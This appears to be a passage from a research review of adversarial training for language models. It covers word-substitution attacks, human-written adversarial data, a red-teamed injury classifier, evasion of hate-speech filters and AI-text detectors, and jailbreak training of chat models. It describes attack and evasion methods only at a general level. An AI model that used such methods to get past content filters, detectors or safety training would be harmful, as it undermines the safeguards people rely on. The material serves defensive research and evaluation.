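Morris and colleagues got a very different result when they added a fixed set of adversarial examples to the MR training data. Neither 7,382 examples from the original TextFooler nor 825 from the stricter version significantly changed BERT's robustness to either attack, averaged over five training runs. The original TextFooler examples slightly lowered accuracy on clean reviews, while the stricter ones slightly raised it. This difference could be due to the quality of the examples, but there were also nine times as many from the original TextFooler. The 2018 paper on the genetic attack also found no benefit from adversarial training, whereas Jin and colleagues reported a small one.

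### What a sound evaluation needs

These findings suggest a set of checks for any claim that a defence makes a text classifier more robust:

1. Run new attacks on the complete system, including any detector or averaging that it uses. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Hauser and colleagues reported success rates below 5% after adding a step that averages predictions over reworded copies, but they describe that step as reversing attacks already made, so an adaptive attack might do much better.
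2. Rescale the temperature of every model in the comparison, including the undefended one. Raina and colleagues recommend fitting it to clean texts as a minimum. Where there is enough computation, search for the most damaging temperature too, and report the lowest accuracy found.
3. Try adversarial examples made against other models. If they fool the defended model more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is probably not working properly.
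4. Keep the limits on alterations the same when comparing attacks. TextFooler had appeared stronger than the genetic attack, but Morris and colleagues traced this to its looser limits. Under TextFooler's own limits on MR, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's greedy search 91.1%.
5. Have people judge successful attacks on both the defended and undefended models. Show them the changed passage and ask whether the original label is still correct. Asking about meaning as well is useful, but the two answers need separate figures, and so does the share of attacks that a detector catches.
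6. Test small edits that should change the answer. A model that has learned to ignore meaning will fail on these. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which an expert wrote about 1,000 such examples from an existing dataset in a week.
7. Decide when to stop training by measuring robustness on held-out texts, then report results on a separate test set. Repeat the training several times, because a two-point gain from a single run may disappear in the next.

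## Experiments in which people write the adversarial examples

In adversarial data collection, a person writes a question or sentence, marks the correct answer and immediately sees how the current model responds. If the model gets it wrong and other people agree with the writer's answer, the example becomes training data. Researchers can then retrain the model and collect more examples. Word-substitution attacks instead rely on software to check whether an altered text still has the same correct answer, and the software is often wrong.

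These examples are adversarial in a wider sense than the earlier ones because the writer doesn't have to modify an existing text. One writer, working from a paragraph about the physicist Michael Faraday's childhood, wrote, "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." The statement follows from the paragraph, but the model labeled it as not following. No synonym swap could have revealed that the model had trouble counting relatives. Examples written by people can therefore test whether adversarial training helps against mistakes that nobody listed in advance, though they are slow and expensive to produce.

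### Training against one kind of distracting sentence

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) combines automatic attacks with human editing. It uses SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. The attack, AddSent, ends the paragraph with a new sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Software changes key words in the question, invents an answer of the same type as the true one, and turns the result into a statement. People then correct the grammar and discard any sentence that conflicts with the true answer.

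One question is which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph is John Elway. With an added sentence about Jeff Dean wearing number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean". The model treated two statements as equivalent although their meanings differ, which is the opposite of the weakness that word substitution exploits.

Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. AddSent cut the average F1 of 16 models from 75.4 to 36.4. Adding one randomly chosen distracting sentence lowered people's F1 only from 92.6 to 89.2.

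They then retrained BiDAF, a model that predates BERT, on the original questions plus a copy of each with a distracting sentence added to its paragraph. They tested it on AddSent and on a variant that puts the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph and uses a different list of invented answers.

| Test | F1, ordinary training | F1, with AddSent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
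| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Variant of AddSent | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The gain against the variant was about a seventh of the gain against AddSent. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had simply learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual invented answers. The variant changes both the position of the added sentence and the invented answers, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

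Software wrote all the distracting sentences in the training data, with no human editing, so they shared patterns that a model could easily learn. Hundreds of human writers should produce more varied examples, which might be harder for a model to handle with a shortcut.

### Questions written to fool a model compared with ordinary ones

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether questions written to fool a model make better training data than ordinary ones. They randomly assigned writers to fool BERT, fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or write questions with no model involved. All the writers worked from the same pool of passages, which came from the openings of Wikipedia articles, and wrote five questions about each passage. Those trying to fool a model earned a bonus for every question the model got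 wrong. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

Random assignment means that differences between the questions come from the task and not from who chose to do it. Kaushik and colleagues also matched the amount of data. For each passage, they counted the questions that had fooled BERT. They then built three training sets with that many questions per passage:

- the questions that fooled BERT
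- a random sample of all the questions from writers who were trying to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded
- a random sample of the ordinary questions.

The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set of about 11,300 questions. Bartolo and colleagues built three of the test sets in 2020 by having people write questions to fool particular models. The last row is the mean over 12 existing datasets from other sources, including the four listed above it.

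| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a sample of all attempts | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| Written to fool BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| Written to fool BiDAF | 46.3% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| SearchQA | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
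| Mean of 12 datasets | 38.0% | 42.6% | 43.9% |

Training RoBERTa on adversarial questions improved its accuracy on other adversarial questions by 6 to 11 points but usually lowered its accuracy on text from new sources. DROP is an exception, but people also wrote its questions so that a model couldn't answer them. BERT also did significantly better on nine of the 12 datasets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on adversarial ones. Training ELECTRA on questions written to fool it didn't help even on the adversarial test sets.

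Most of the drop in RoBERTa's average score comes from keeping only the successful questions. Training on a sample of all attempts lowers the score by 1.3 points compared with training on ordinary questions, while training on only the successful ones lowers it by 5.9.

Mixing in ordinary data doesn't fully solve the problem. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the 12 datasets after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the questions that fooled BERT lowered the average to 42.2%, even though it made the training set 50% larger. Adding the sample of all attempts instead raised the average slightly, to 47.0%, and adding ordinary questions raised it to 47.7%.

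One likely cause is that writers learned which kinds of questions the model answered well and avoided them. Of the 1,130 held-out questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gets few examples of questions about dates, which are common in ordinary tests.

Wrong labels may also contribute, though Kaushik and colleagues did not test this. If a writer marks the wrong answer and the model gives the right one, the question counts as having fooled the model. Suppose that 5 of 100 questions are mislabelled and the model answers all five correctly, but it gets 20 of the other 95 wrong. Mislabelled questions then make up 5% of all the questions but 20% of those counted as fooling the model. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, so some wrong labels probably remained, even though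 the researchers threw out the work of writers who made many mistakes.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik and colleagues collected their questions in a single round, against fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that the benefits would appear only after many rounds (*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, 2021). If researchers retrain the model after each round, old tricks stop working and writers have to find new ones.

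The researchers used only ten paragraphs so that they could afford 20 rounds. Writers produced sentences about a paragraph, and the model's task was to judge whether each sentence definitely followed from it. In each round, one group wrote 550 sentences with no model involved, another wrote 550 against a fixed model, and a third wrote 550 against a model that was retrained after every round. At least three other workers then labelled each sentence without seeing the writer's label, and the researchers discarded sentences without strong agreement on the label. This left 7,684 sentences from the no-model group, 7,102 from the fixed-model group and 6,911 from the retrained-model group, so the adversarial data had no advantage in quantity.

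The main test used nearly 1,000 new sentences about the same paragraphs, which researchers wrote without a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. After that, its benefit levelled off, while the adversarial data continued to help. By round 20, the model trained on data from the retrained-model group reached 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%.

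Training on the adversarial sentences also helped a different model, ALBERT, though by less. ALBERT scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary sentences, 84.6% with those from the fixed-model group and 85.8% with those from the retrained-model group. The benefit was therefore not limited to correcting mistakes specific to the model that the writers had been trying to fool.

The sentences from the retrained-model group were also longer, more varied and harder to label without the paragraphs. A model that saw only the sentences labeled 75.4% of the ordinary data correctly, compared with 69.7% of the data from the retrained-model group. Training on data with fewer clues in the sentences themselves should make a model rely more on the paragraph.

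### Why the two results differ

The number of rounds can't explain the whole difference. In the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, one set of sentences was written against a fixed model for 20 rounds, which is much like one long round and resembles what Kaushik and colleagues did. Training on these sentences still gave significantly better results than training on ordinary ones. Retraining the model between rounds improved the results further.

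The choice of test sets explains more of the difference between the two studies' results. Wallace and colleagues mainly tested new sentences about paragraphs that the model had already trained on, whereas Kaushik and colleagues tested questions from 12 other datasets. When Wallace and colleagues also tried two datasets from elsewhere, all three kinds of training data gave about the same accuracy as the starting model, which had not been trained on any of the new sentences. So neither study found a general benefit on ordinary text from new sources, where Kaushik and colleagues usually found harm and Wallace and colleagues found no effect.

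How much of each passage the writers covered probably matters too. Wallace and colleagues had roughly 700 training sentences for each paragraph, while the questions that fooled BERT averaged about three per passage. Even writers who avoid easy topics are likely to cover most of a paragraph's content in 700 sentences, but three difficult questions cover very little of it. The two experiments also used different tasks, and only Wallace and colleagues had other people check every label.

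There is some reason for caution about the 26% figure, because three of the paper's authors wrote 680 of the test sentences and wanted the test to be challenging. They did not use a model to choose the sentences, but researchers who know what usually fools these models may write sentences that resemble adversarial ones. A second test, on held-out sentences pooled from all three groups, showed the same trend, but two of those groups were trying to fool a model. Wallace and colleagues call for similar experiments on other tasks and on more paragraphs.

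### A classifier meant never to miss an injury

Higher average accuracy is not enough if a single mistake could be disastrous. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests whether adversarial training can make failures extremely rare. It uses a harmless task as a stand-in for a dangerous one. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and a classifier, a version of DeBERTa with 304 million parameters, has to block any continuation in which a character is injured.

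They first trained the classifier on labelled story excerpts, then added three kinds of adversarial example in turn:

1. Contractors wrote injurious excerpts that the classifier rated as safe.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier also rated as safe.
3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with an editing tool that showed which words affected the classifier's score and suggested alternatives.

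Contractors labelled the examples from all three stages. Each classifier trained on 166,210 excerpts, with adversarial examples replacing some of the original ones, so later classifiers did not benefit from more data.

The researchers then paid contractors to attack the finished classifiers and measured the average time it took to find a failure. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Attack | Before adversarial training | After all three stages |
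|---|---|---|
| With the editing tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

This measure avoids several problems with automatic attacks. The contractors wrote new attacks for each classifier, and other people confirmed that the successful rewrites described injuries. In the main comparison, each contractor worked on a randomly chosen classifier each day without knowing which one it was. The doubling in search time is therefore probably real. But both attacks had also supplied training examples, so the result mainly concerns resistance to familiar kinds of attack, which is one of the weaker senses of robustness. Even with the doubled search time, an attacker can find a new failure in under an hour.

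Adversarial training did not make the classifier worse on ordinary stories. The researchers set a strict threshold, blocking any continuation the classifier scored above about 0.2%. On about 100,000 new excerpts, 2,447 of which contained injuries, every version of the classifier missed two or three of the injuries and wrongly blocked about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. Raters still found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones, because the language model could write another continuation when one was blocked.

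This test was too small to show whether adversarial training made ordinary failures rarer. The classifier missed two injuries before adversarial training and two after it. A count of two has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 7.2, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Even if adversarial training had halved the rate, the test would not have detected the change.

The team later judged its results weaker than it had hoped and said that its first public account had been too positive. After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the editing tool to write a continuation in which a character dies suddenly and graphically. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter.

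The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as an injury that a character only hints at. This is unsurprising, since they were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text. The paper reports that failures became less severe after adversarial training, but the evidence is one researcher's ratings of ten excerpts per classifier. The graphic example suggests that severe failures remained and that the contractors had little reason to look for them.

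The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise its attackers' style. If the tool tends to produce odd phrasing, a classifier can learn to flag odd phrasing without getting better at recognising injuries, much as BiDAF learned to ignore the last sentence. The researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks. They thought frequent retraining would have forced the contractors to find new ones, as it apparently did for Wallace and colleagues.

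They also suggested that the model may have been too small to learn much from several thousand difficult examples. It rated over 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as more likely safe than injurious, though about two thirds of them described injuries. A larger model might do better, so the experiment is weak evidence about the limits of adversarial training in general.

### Estimating the failures that nobody has found

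A search by people can prove that failures exist, but an unsuccessful search cannot prove that none are left. Random sampling does give a limit. If $n$ randomly chosen inputs produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a classifier fails on fewer than one story in a million, researchers would need about three million labelled stories with no failures among them. Ziegler and colleagues had about 100,000 and already found failures. Even with enough stories, that failure rate would apply only to stories like the ones in the sample, and an attacker can choose unusual ones.

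Search time has no comparable formula. If contractors take twice as long to find a failure, failures may have become rarer across all possible stories, or only the contractors' favourite tricks may have stopped working. Researchers could distinguish these cases by bringing in attackers who took no part in the training and who use different methods. Ziegler and colleagues did something like this informally when members of the research team attacked the classifier using their own strategies. They found more explicit injuries than the contractors had.

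The classifier that had gone through all three stages resisted most examples written against earlier versions. Examples written against this final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so its remaining failures were mostly old ones that training had missed rather than new ones it had caused. The comparison doesn't show how many old failures remain.

### Adversarial examples written by language models

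People can write only a few successful adversarial examples an hour, so researchers would like language models to do more of the work. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model as an attacker in 2022 but did not succeed. More recent work with chat models has made progress. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses a method called Rainbow Teaming to generate varied adversarial prompts and then trains Llama 2-chat on them. It reports much better robustness with no loss of general ability, and predicts further gains from alternating between attack and training over several rounds.

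The main risk is again that the examples are too narrow. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarially trained chat models can still fail when someone just rephrases a request in the past tense or translates it. They argue that the training prompts cover too little of what people might write. Their method uses a diffusion language model to generate a wider range of likely prompts and combines these with embedding-space training. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods. The generated prompts are only as varied as the model that writes them, so it would be useful to know how long human attackers need to break a model trained this way.

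## Gains reported in particular applications

Developers of hate-speech filters, translation systems, programming tools and detectors of machine-written text have also tried adversarial training. Their reported gains range from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points, and many of the largest come from tests that use the same attack as in training, on similar text.

### Hate speech and toxic comments

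People who post abuse have a reason to disguise it, and undefended filters are easy to evade. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) describes one hate-speech classifier whose accuracy fell to 13.1% under attack.

Omar and Mohaisen (2022), in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, review earlier attempts to improve robustness. Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) doubled the training data with randomly altered copies. Dinan and colleagues (2019) had people attack a toxicity classifier and then retrained it on those attacks. Tran and colleagues (2020) applied adversarial training to a BERT model. All three reported better robustness. Omar and Mohaisen object that such work treats the data as fixed, whereas a filter in use keeps receiving new material.

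In one study, researchers attacked three classifiers with word substitutions in the style of TextFooler and retrained them on adversarial examples made from tweets labelled for irony. Before retraining, BERT's accuracy was 92.6% on the unmodified irony tweets and 12.7% on the adversarial ones. Retraining raised the latter to 78.4%. Its accuracy under attack rose far less on two other sets of tweets, from 13.4% to 21.7% on hate speech and from 8.0% to 16.7% on offensive language. The other two classifiers gained 52 and 55 points on adversarial irony tweets and between 5 and 8 points on the other two sets.

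The irony figure is probably too high, because the test examples seem to come from the original attack rather than a new one against the retrained model. Yoo and Qi's model resisted old examples far better than new ones. The other two figures may be too low. An ironic tweet need not be hateful, so training on irony could make a classifier worse at spotting hate even in unaltered tweets. Omar and Mohaisen don't report accuracy on unaltered tweets after retraining, which would have shown whether this happened.

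*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) shows that the gain from adversarial training can depend heavily on the dataset. It trained BERT and RoBERTa on three clean texts for every adversarial one. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, this raised accuracy on adversarial examples by 45.3 points for BERT and 58.9 for RoBERTa. The test examples probably came from the same attacks as the training examples.

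On Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, the same augmentation lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. Switching off two attention heads (components that relate words in a text to each other) protected the Jigsaw classifiers at least as well and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. The paper's explanation is that a few heads cause most of the vulnerability on Jigsaw, while the vulnerability on ToxiGen is spread across the network. Embedding-space training with a single gradient step failed completely on Jigsaw but was stable on ToxiGen.

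Single-step training is still attractive because it takes little compute. *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025), a competition entry for detecting hate speech in Bengali, used it because it took half as long as PGD.

### Translation of misspelled text

The errors in text given to translation systems are mostly accidental. Researchers usually train these systems on random misspellings rather than searching for the most damaging ones, so this is adversarial training only in a loose sense. Because collections of real spelling mistakes exist, researchers can cleanly test whether training on random misspellings also helps with real ones.

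Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained a translation system that builds each word from its letters. They scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. To test it on real errors, they replaced every word that had a misspelling in their collection with a misspelled version, which changed about 40% of the words in German. The German-to-English score fell from 34.8 to 14.0.

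They then trained the system on words with scrambled letters and keyboard typos. Its score on keyboard typos rose from 6.4 to 31.2, but its score on real errors rose only from 14.0 to 15.6. The French system gained about as little on real errors, and the Czech system lost 1.5 points. Training on scrambled letters alone lowered the French system's score on keyboard typos from 8.3 to 3.1.

Adding real errors to the German training data raised the score on real errors to 31.6. However, the training and test errors came from the same list, which covered only 1,344 German words, so the training data included some of the test misspellings.

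Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got a better result from artificial errors alone. They left 60% of words clean and deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped a letter in each of the others, with new errors on every pass through the data. With the maximum rate of real errors, the German score rose from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the loss caused by the errors. The score on clean German text fell from 34.2 to 33.5. The training recovered 28% of the loss for French and 21% for Czech.

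Deleted letters seem to explain much of the difference between the two papers. When Karpukhin and colleagues left deletions out of their artificial errors, their German score fell back to 15.0. Belinkov and Bisk had not used deletions, but 32% of the about 40 real German errors they inspected were missing letters. Artificial errors can therefore help with real ones, as long as the two are similar.

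The benefit did not extend to social media posts. On Reddit posts, Karpukhin and colleagues' training lowered the score from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and raised it from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Misspellings are only a small part of what makes such posts unusual. Training on random letter changes is unlikely to prepare a system for deliberate abbreviations, such as "catho" for the French word "catholique".

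### Source code

Models that read programs allow an unusually fair test of adversarial training, because an attacker can rename a variable without changing what the program does. This mostly removes the doubt, common with altered sentences, about whether the meaning has stayed the same.

In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) trained five kinds of network to infer types in JavaScript and TypeScript, such as whether a variable holds a number or text. Renaming a variable from "hex" to "color" could make a model infer the wrong type. They counted a prediction as robust only if it stayed correct under every change tried in a search of up to 1,300 steps.

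Adversarial training on the same kinds of change used in the test raised one network's robustness by 7.0 points, from 44.9% to 51.9%, and another's by 5.8 points, from 52.1% to 57.9%. The other three gained 2.7, 2.6 and 0.2 points. Accuracy on unaltered examples fell by 0.6 to 1.3 points in all five. The robustness gains are small for a test on familiar attacks, and mislabelled examples are unlikely to be the reason.

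Bielik and Vechev blame the length of the input. The networks read the whole program, so a change anywhere can disturb every prediction. They also removed the parts of the program irrelevant to a prediction and trained models in sequence, with the first predicting only where it was confident. With these additions, the robustness of the second network reached 67.0%.

### Detectors of machine-written text

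People can use a paraphrasing program to help machine-written text evade detection. *Iron Sharpens Iron*, whose results for embedding-space training were mixed, also tested data augmentation. Training the detector on paraphrased text cut the success rate of a paraphrasing attack from 70.6% to 6.3%, but only cut that of another attack, TextFooler, from 72.3% to 70.0%. Training on edited text cut the success rate of a mixture of small edits from 34.7% to 4.6%, but paraphrasing still succeeded 54.7% of the time.

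*Iron Sharpens Iron* proposes a defence, GREATER, that did much better. It trains an attacker and a detector together. The attacker replaces the words that most affect the detector's output, and the detector immediately trains on the result. The average success rate across all tested attacks fell from 45.2% to 5.5%. TextFooler's success rate fell from 72.3% to 6.1%, although it was not used in training. GREATER's own attack remained the most effective, but its success rate fell from 96.6% to 46.1%.

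All these attacks alter only machine-written text. A detector could resist them by labeling any odd text as machine-written, but it would then mislabel the writing of a person who makes many typing errors. The attack success rate does not measure such mistakes, so a test of the detector should also include altered human writing.

In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) set a harder task with four labels: human-written, lightly edited by AI, heavily rewritten by AI and fully AI-generated. Their detector was based on Longformer, a relative of BERT for long texts. They trained it on news articles and on versions that GPT-4o had edited or written, then added paraphrases from a model called DIPPER to the training data.

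On unaltered texts, the detector's accuracy was 98.1% without training on the paraphrases and 98.6% with it. On a test set that included new DIPPER paraphrases, the training raised accuracy from 77.0% to 94.8%. The gain was larger, from 62.1% to 86.9%, when the test paraphrases came from GPT-5.1, whose paraphrases the detector had not trained on. Training on a quarter as many DIPPER paraphrases raised accuracy on the DIPPER test set to 90.8%, and paraphrasing the training texts twice brought no further improvement.

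The gain is larger on the unseen paraphraser, GPT-5.1, partly because of how the test sets were built. The published percentages fit a clean set of 359 texts and a DIPPER set of 629, which suggests that the DIPPER set contains the clean set plus 270 paraphrases. If so, accuracy on the DIPPER paraphrases alone rose from about 49% to 90%, a gain of 41 points. The GPT-5.1 percentages also fit 359 texts. If about 90 of these are unaltered human articles, the gain on the GPT-5.1 paraphrases is about 33 points, and it is lower if there are fewer. On these estimates, most of the gain carries over to the unseen paraphraser.

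The detector may also have learned to recognise paraphrasing software, since Zhao and colleagues paraphrased only the three classes that involve AI. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) gives some support for this. Paraphrasing both human and machine text shrank the gap between their average scores on one detector from 4.80 to 1.18, because the output mostly reflected the paraphraser's own style. A detector that has learned this style can rule out "human-written" without measuring how much AI help the original text had.

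### Do the gains shrink under unseen attacks?

The table gives scores before and after training, with the gain in points in brackets. Translation scores are in BLEU and the rest are percentages. For *Iron Sharpens Iron*, the figures are the share of attacks that failed, so higher is better throughout. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Study, task and model | Clean score | Attack or errors used in training | Unseen attack, errors or dataset |
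|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and Mohaisen: tweets, BERT | 92.6 before training | 12.7 → 78.4 (+65.7) | Same attack on hate speech: 13.4 → 21.7 (+8.3) |
| *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*: ToxiGen, RoBERTa | – | +58.9 (probably the same attacks) | – |
| Belinkov and Bisk: German to English, letter-based network | 34.8 → 32.0 | Keyboard typos: 6.4 → 31.2 (+24.8) | Real errors: 14.0 → 15.6 (+1.6) |
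| Karpukhin and colleagues: German to English, transformer | 34.2 → 33.5 | – | Real errors: 12.5 → 23.3 (+10.9) |
| Bielik and Vechev: type inference, best of five networks | 88.2 → 87.5 | Program changes: 44.9 → 51.9 (+7.0) | – |
| *Iron Sharpens Iron*: training on paraphrases, XLM-RoBERTa | – | Paraphrasing: 29.4 → 93.7 (+64.3) | TextFooler: 27.7 → 30.0 (+2.3) |
| *Iron Sharpens Iron*: GREATER, XLM-RoBERTa | – | Own attack: 3.4 → 53.9 (+50.5) | TextFooler: 27.7 → 93.9 (+66.2) |
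| Zhao and colleagues: AI involvement in news, Longformer | 98.1 → 98.6 | DIPPER: 77.0 → 94.8 (+17.8) | GPT-5.1: 62.1 → 86.9 (+24.8) |

Five rows of the table include results for both familiar and unfamiliar attacks. In three of them, at least 85% of the gain disappears on the unfamiliar attack. The models in those three rows were all trained on a fixed set of examples of one or two kinds. Zhao and colleagues also used a fixed set like this, but their unfamiliar attack was another paraphraser, so it was similar to the one used in training.

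GREATER is the exception. Its training attack fooled the undefended detector more often than TextFooler did, and it kept changing as the detector improved. Training against a strong word-replacement attack may also protect against weaker ones. That wouldn't explain why the success rate of paraphrasing attacks also fell, from 70.6% to 3.5%, so it would be useful to know how GREATER classifies unusual human writing.

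### Small gains that do not mean a weak method

A model that already resists an attack gains less from adversarial training. *Iron Sharpens Iron* applied GREATER to seven other models and tested them against the same paraphrasing attack. The attack's success rate fell by 80 points on XLM-RoBERTa Large, from 82.0% to 1.7%, but only by 19 points on DeBERTa Base, from 23.0% to about 4%.

Newer translation models also start out more robust than older ones. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared systems by how many points of translation quality they would lose if every word had two letters swapped. On clean English-to-French text, all the systems scored between 87 and 89 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. By this measure, a conventional system lost 71 points with the swapped letters and TowerInstruct, a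 language model with 7 billion parameters, lost 19. GPT-3.5 lost only about 4, which is the most that even a perfect defence could add. None of the open models had been trained specifically for robustness.

Two multilingual systems of similar size, with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, differed greatly, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that typing errors still consistently lowered the performance of 18 open models, especially on tasks that involve reasoning or writing.

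Mild attacks limit the gain in the same way. When Karpukhin and colleagues misspelled only 2% to 3% of words, their ordinary systems lost 0.9 to 2.3 BLEU points, and training on artificial errors changed the scores by −0.1 to +1.2 points. At the highest error rate, such training raised the German score by 10.9 points.

Small test sets make it hard to tell whether a modest gain exists at all. Suppose accuracy under attack is 50% before training and 52% after, and each model faces its own random sample of $n$ texts. For the two-point difference to reach the usual 95% threshold, $n$ has to be at least

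$$\frac{1.96^2\,(0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.52 \times 0.48)}{0.02^2} \approx 4{,}800$$

With 1,000 texts per model, chance alone could easily produce a difference of four points. Even with 4,800 texts per model, a study would miss a true two-point gain about half the time. It would need about 9,800 to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain.

Testing both models on the same texts requires far fewer texts than testing each on different ones, because only the texts on which the models differ affect the comparison. If training corrects 6% of the answers and makes another 4% wrong, about 960 texts are enough to reach the threshold.

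Omar and Mohaisen used 200 adversarial examples per run. If the runs are treated as separate samples, BERT's gain of 8.3 points on hate speech slightly exceeds its margin of error of about 7.4 points. The other two classifiers' gains on hate speech, 6.9 and 5.6 points, are within the margin of error. But all six results on the new tweets were improvements, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

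Results also vary between training runs, which adds uncertainty that a larger test set would not remove. Bielik and Vechev trained every network three times. For the network that gained 2.7 points, the standard deviation between runs was 1.2 points before adversarial training and 2.6 after, so the gain could be due to chance.

### Why the results cannot be pooled

An average of the gains in the table would mean very little, because it would mix BLEU points with percentages and random typos with deliberate attacks, and would depend heavily on which rows were included. Comparing a familiar attack with an unfamiliar one on the same model is safer, because the task and the starting model stay the same.

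The published studies are also unlikely to be typical. A developer who tries adversarial training on a spam filter and sees no benefit has little reason to write a paper about it, and journals and conferences tend to prefer positive results. The researchers' aims also matter. *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Zhao and colleagues, and Karpukhin and colleagues each propose a training method and report large gains from it. Omar and Mohaisen set out to show the limits of adversarial training. Bielik and Vechev used plain adversarial training as the baseline for their own method, which looks better when the baseline does poorly.

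## Adversarial training of chat models against jailbreaks

Developers use adversarial training to teach chat models to refuse harmful requests, however people word them, and still answer harmless ones usefully. They train for this general behaviour because a chat model can answer the same request in many acceptable ways, and nobody can list every harmful request. A spam filter or a translation system, by contrast, has a correct output for each input, and adversarial training teaches it to keep producing that output.

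### Judging whether an attack worked

Unlike an attack on a classifier, a jailbreak doesn't have to keep the meaning of the original text. Hu and colleagues point out that the harm is in the answer, whatever prompt produced it. This removes the problem of synonyms that change the text's meaning, but somebody now has to decide whether each answer is harmful.

Researchers usually use software to decide whether an attack succeeded, and its mistakes can be large. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 harmful prompts to each of seven open chat models. A simple rule counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least 50 characters and contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. By this rule, the success rate was 16.8% against Llama 3 8B and 40.8% against its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. But the listed phrases were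 written only with straight apostrophes, so the rule missed refusals with curly ones. These refusals made up 49 of the 102 "successes" against Llama 3.1. When a language model judged the answers instead, the success rate was 17.2% against Llama 3 and 18.4% against Llama 3.1.

The language-model judge's ratings are also questionable. Across all seven models, the judge rated 29.1% of answers as at least partly harmful but only 2.6% as fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated it against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did.

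Measured jailbreak success rates also depend on how much text the model is allowed to write. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that this could change the rates by up to 30% in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful requests. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and trained a classifier to judge the answers. Jailbreak success rates from different papers are therefore at least as hard to compare as the TextFooler results on BERT.

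### The training objective

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, describe the objective that most of these methods share. Take a harmful request $x$, a refusal $r$ such as "Sorry, I can't do that", and a harmful answer $h$. The attack looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\delta'\in\mathcal{S}}\; \log p_\theta(h \mid x+\delta')$$

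Training then lowers the loss

$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log p_\theta(h \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(a \mid q)$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third keeps the model useful by training it on an ordinary question $q$ with a good answer $a$. The change $\delta$ can be extra text or a shift in the model's embeddings.

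Adversarial training of chat models differs slightly from the min-max objective for classifiers, in which the attack raises the same loss that training lowers. The attack on a chat model is optimized to produce one particular harmful answer, so it may miss a change that makes refusal less likely in some other way.

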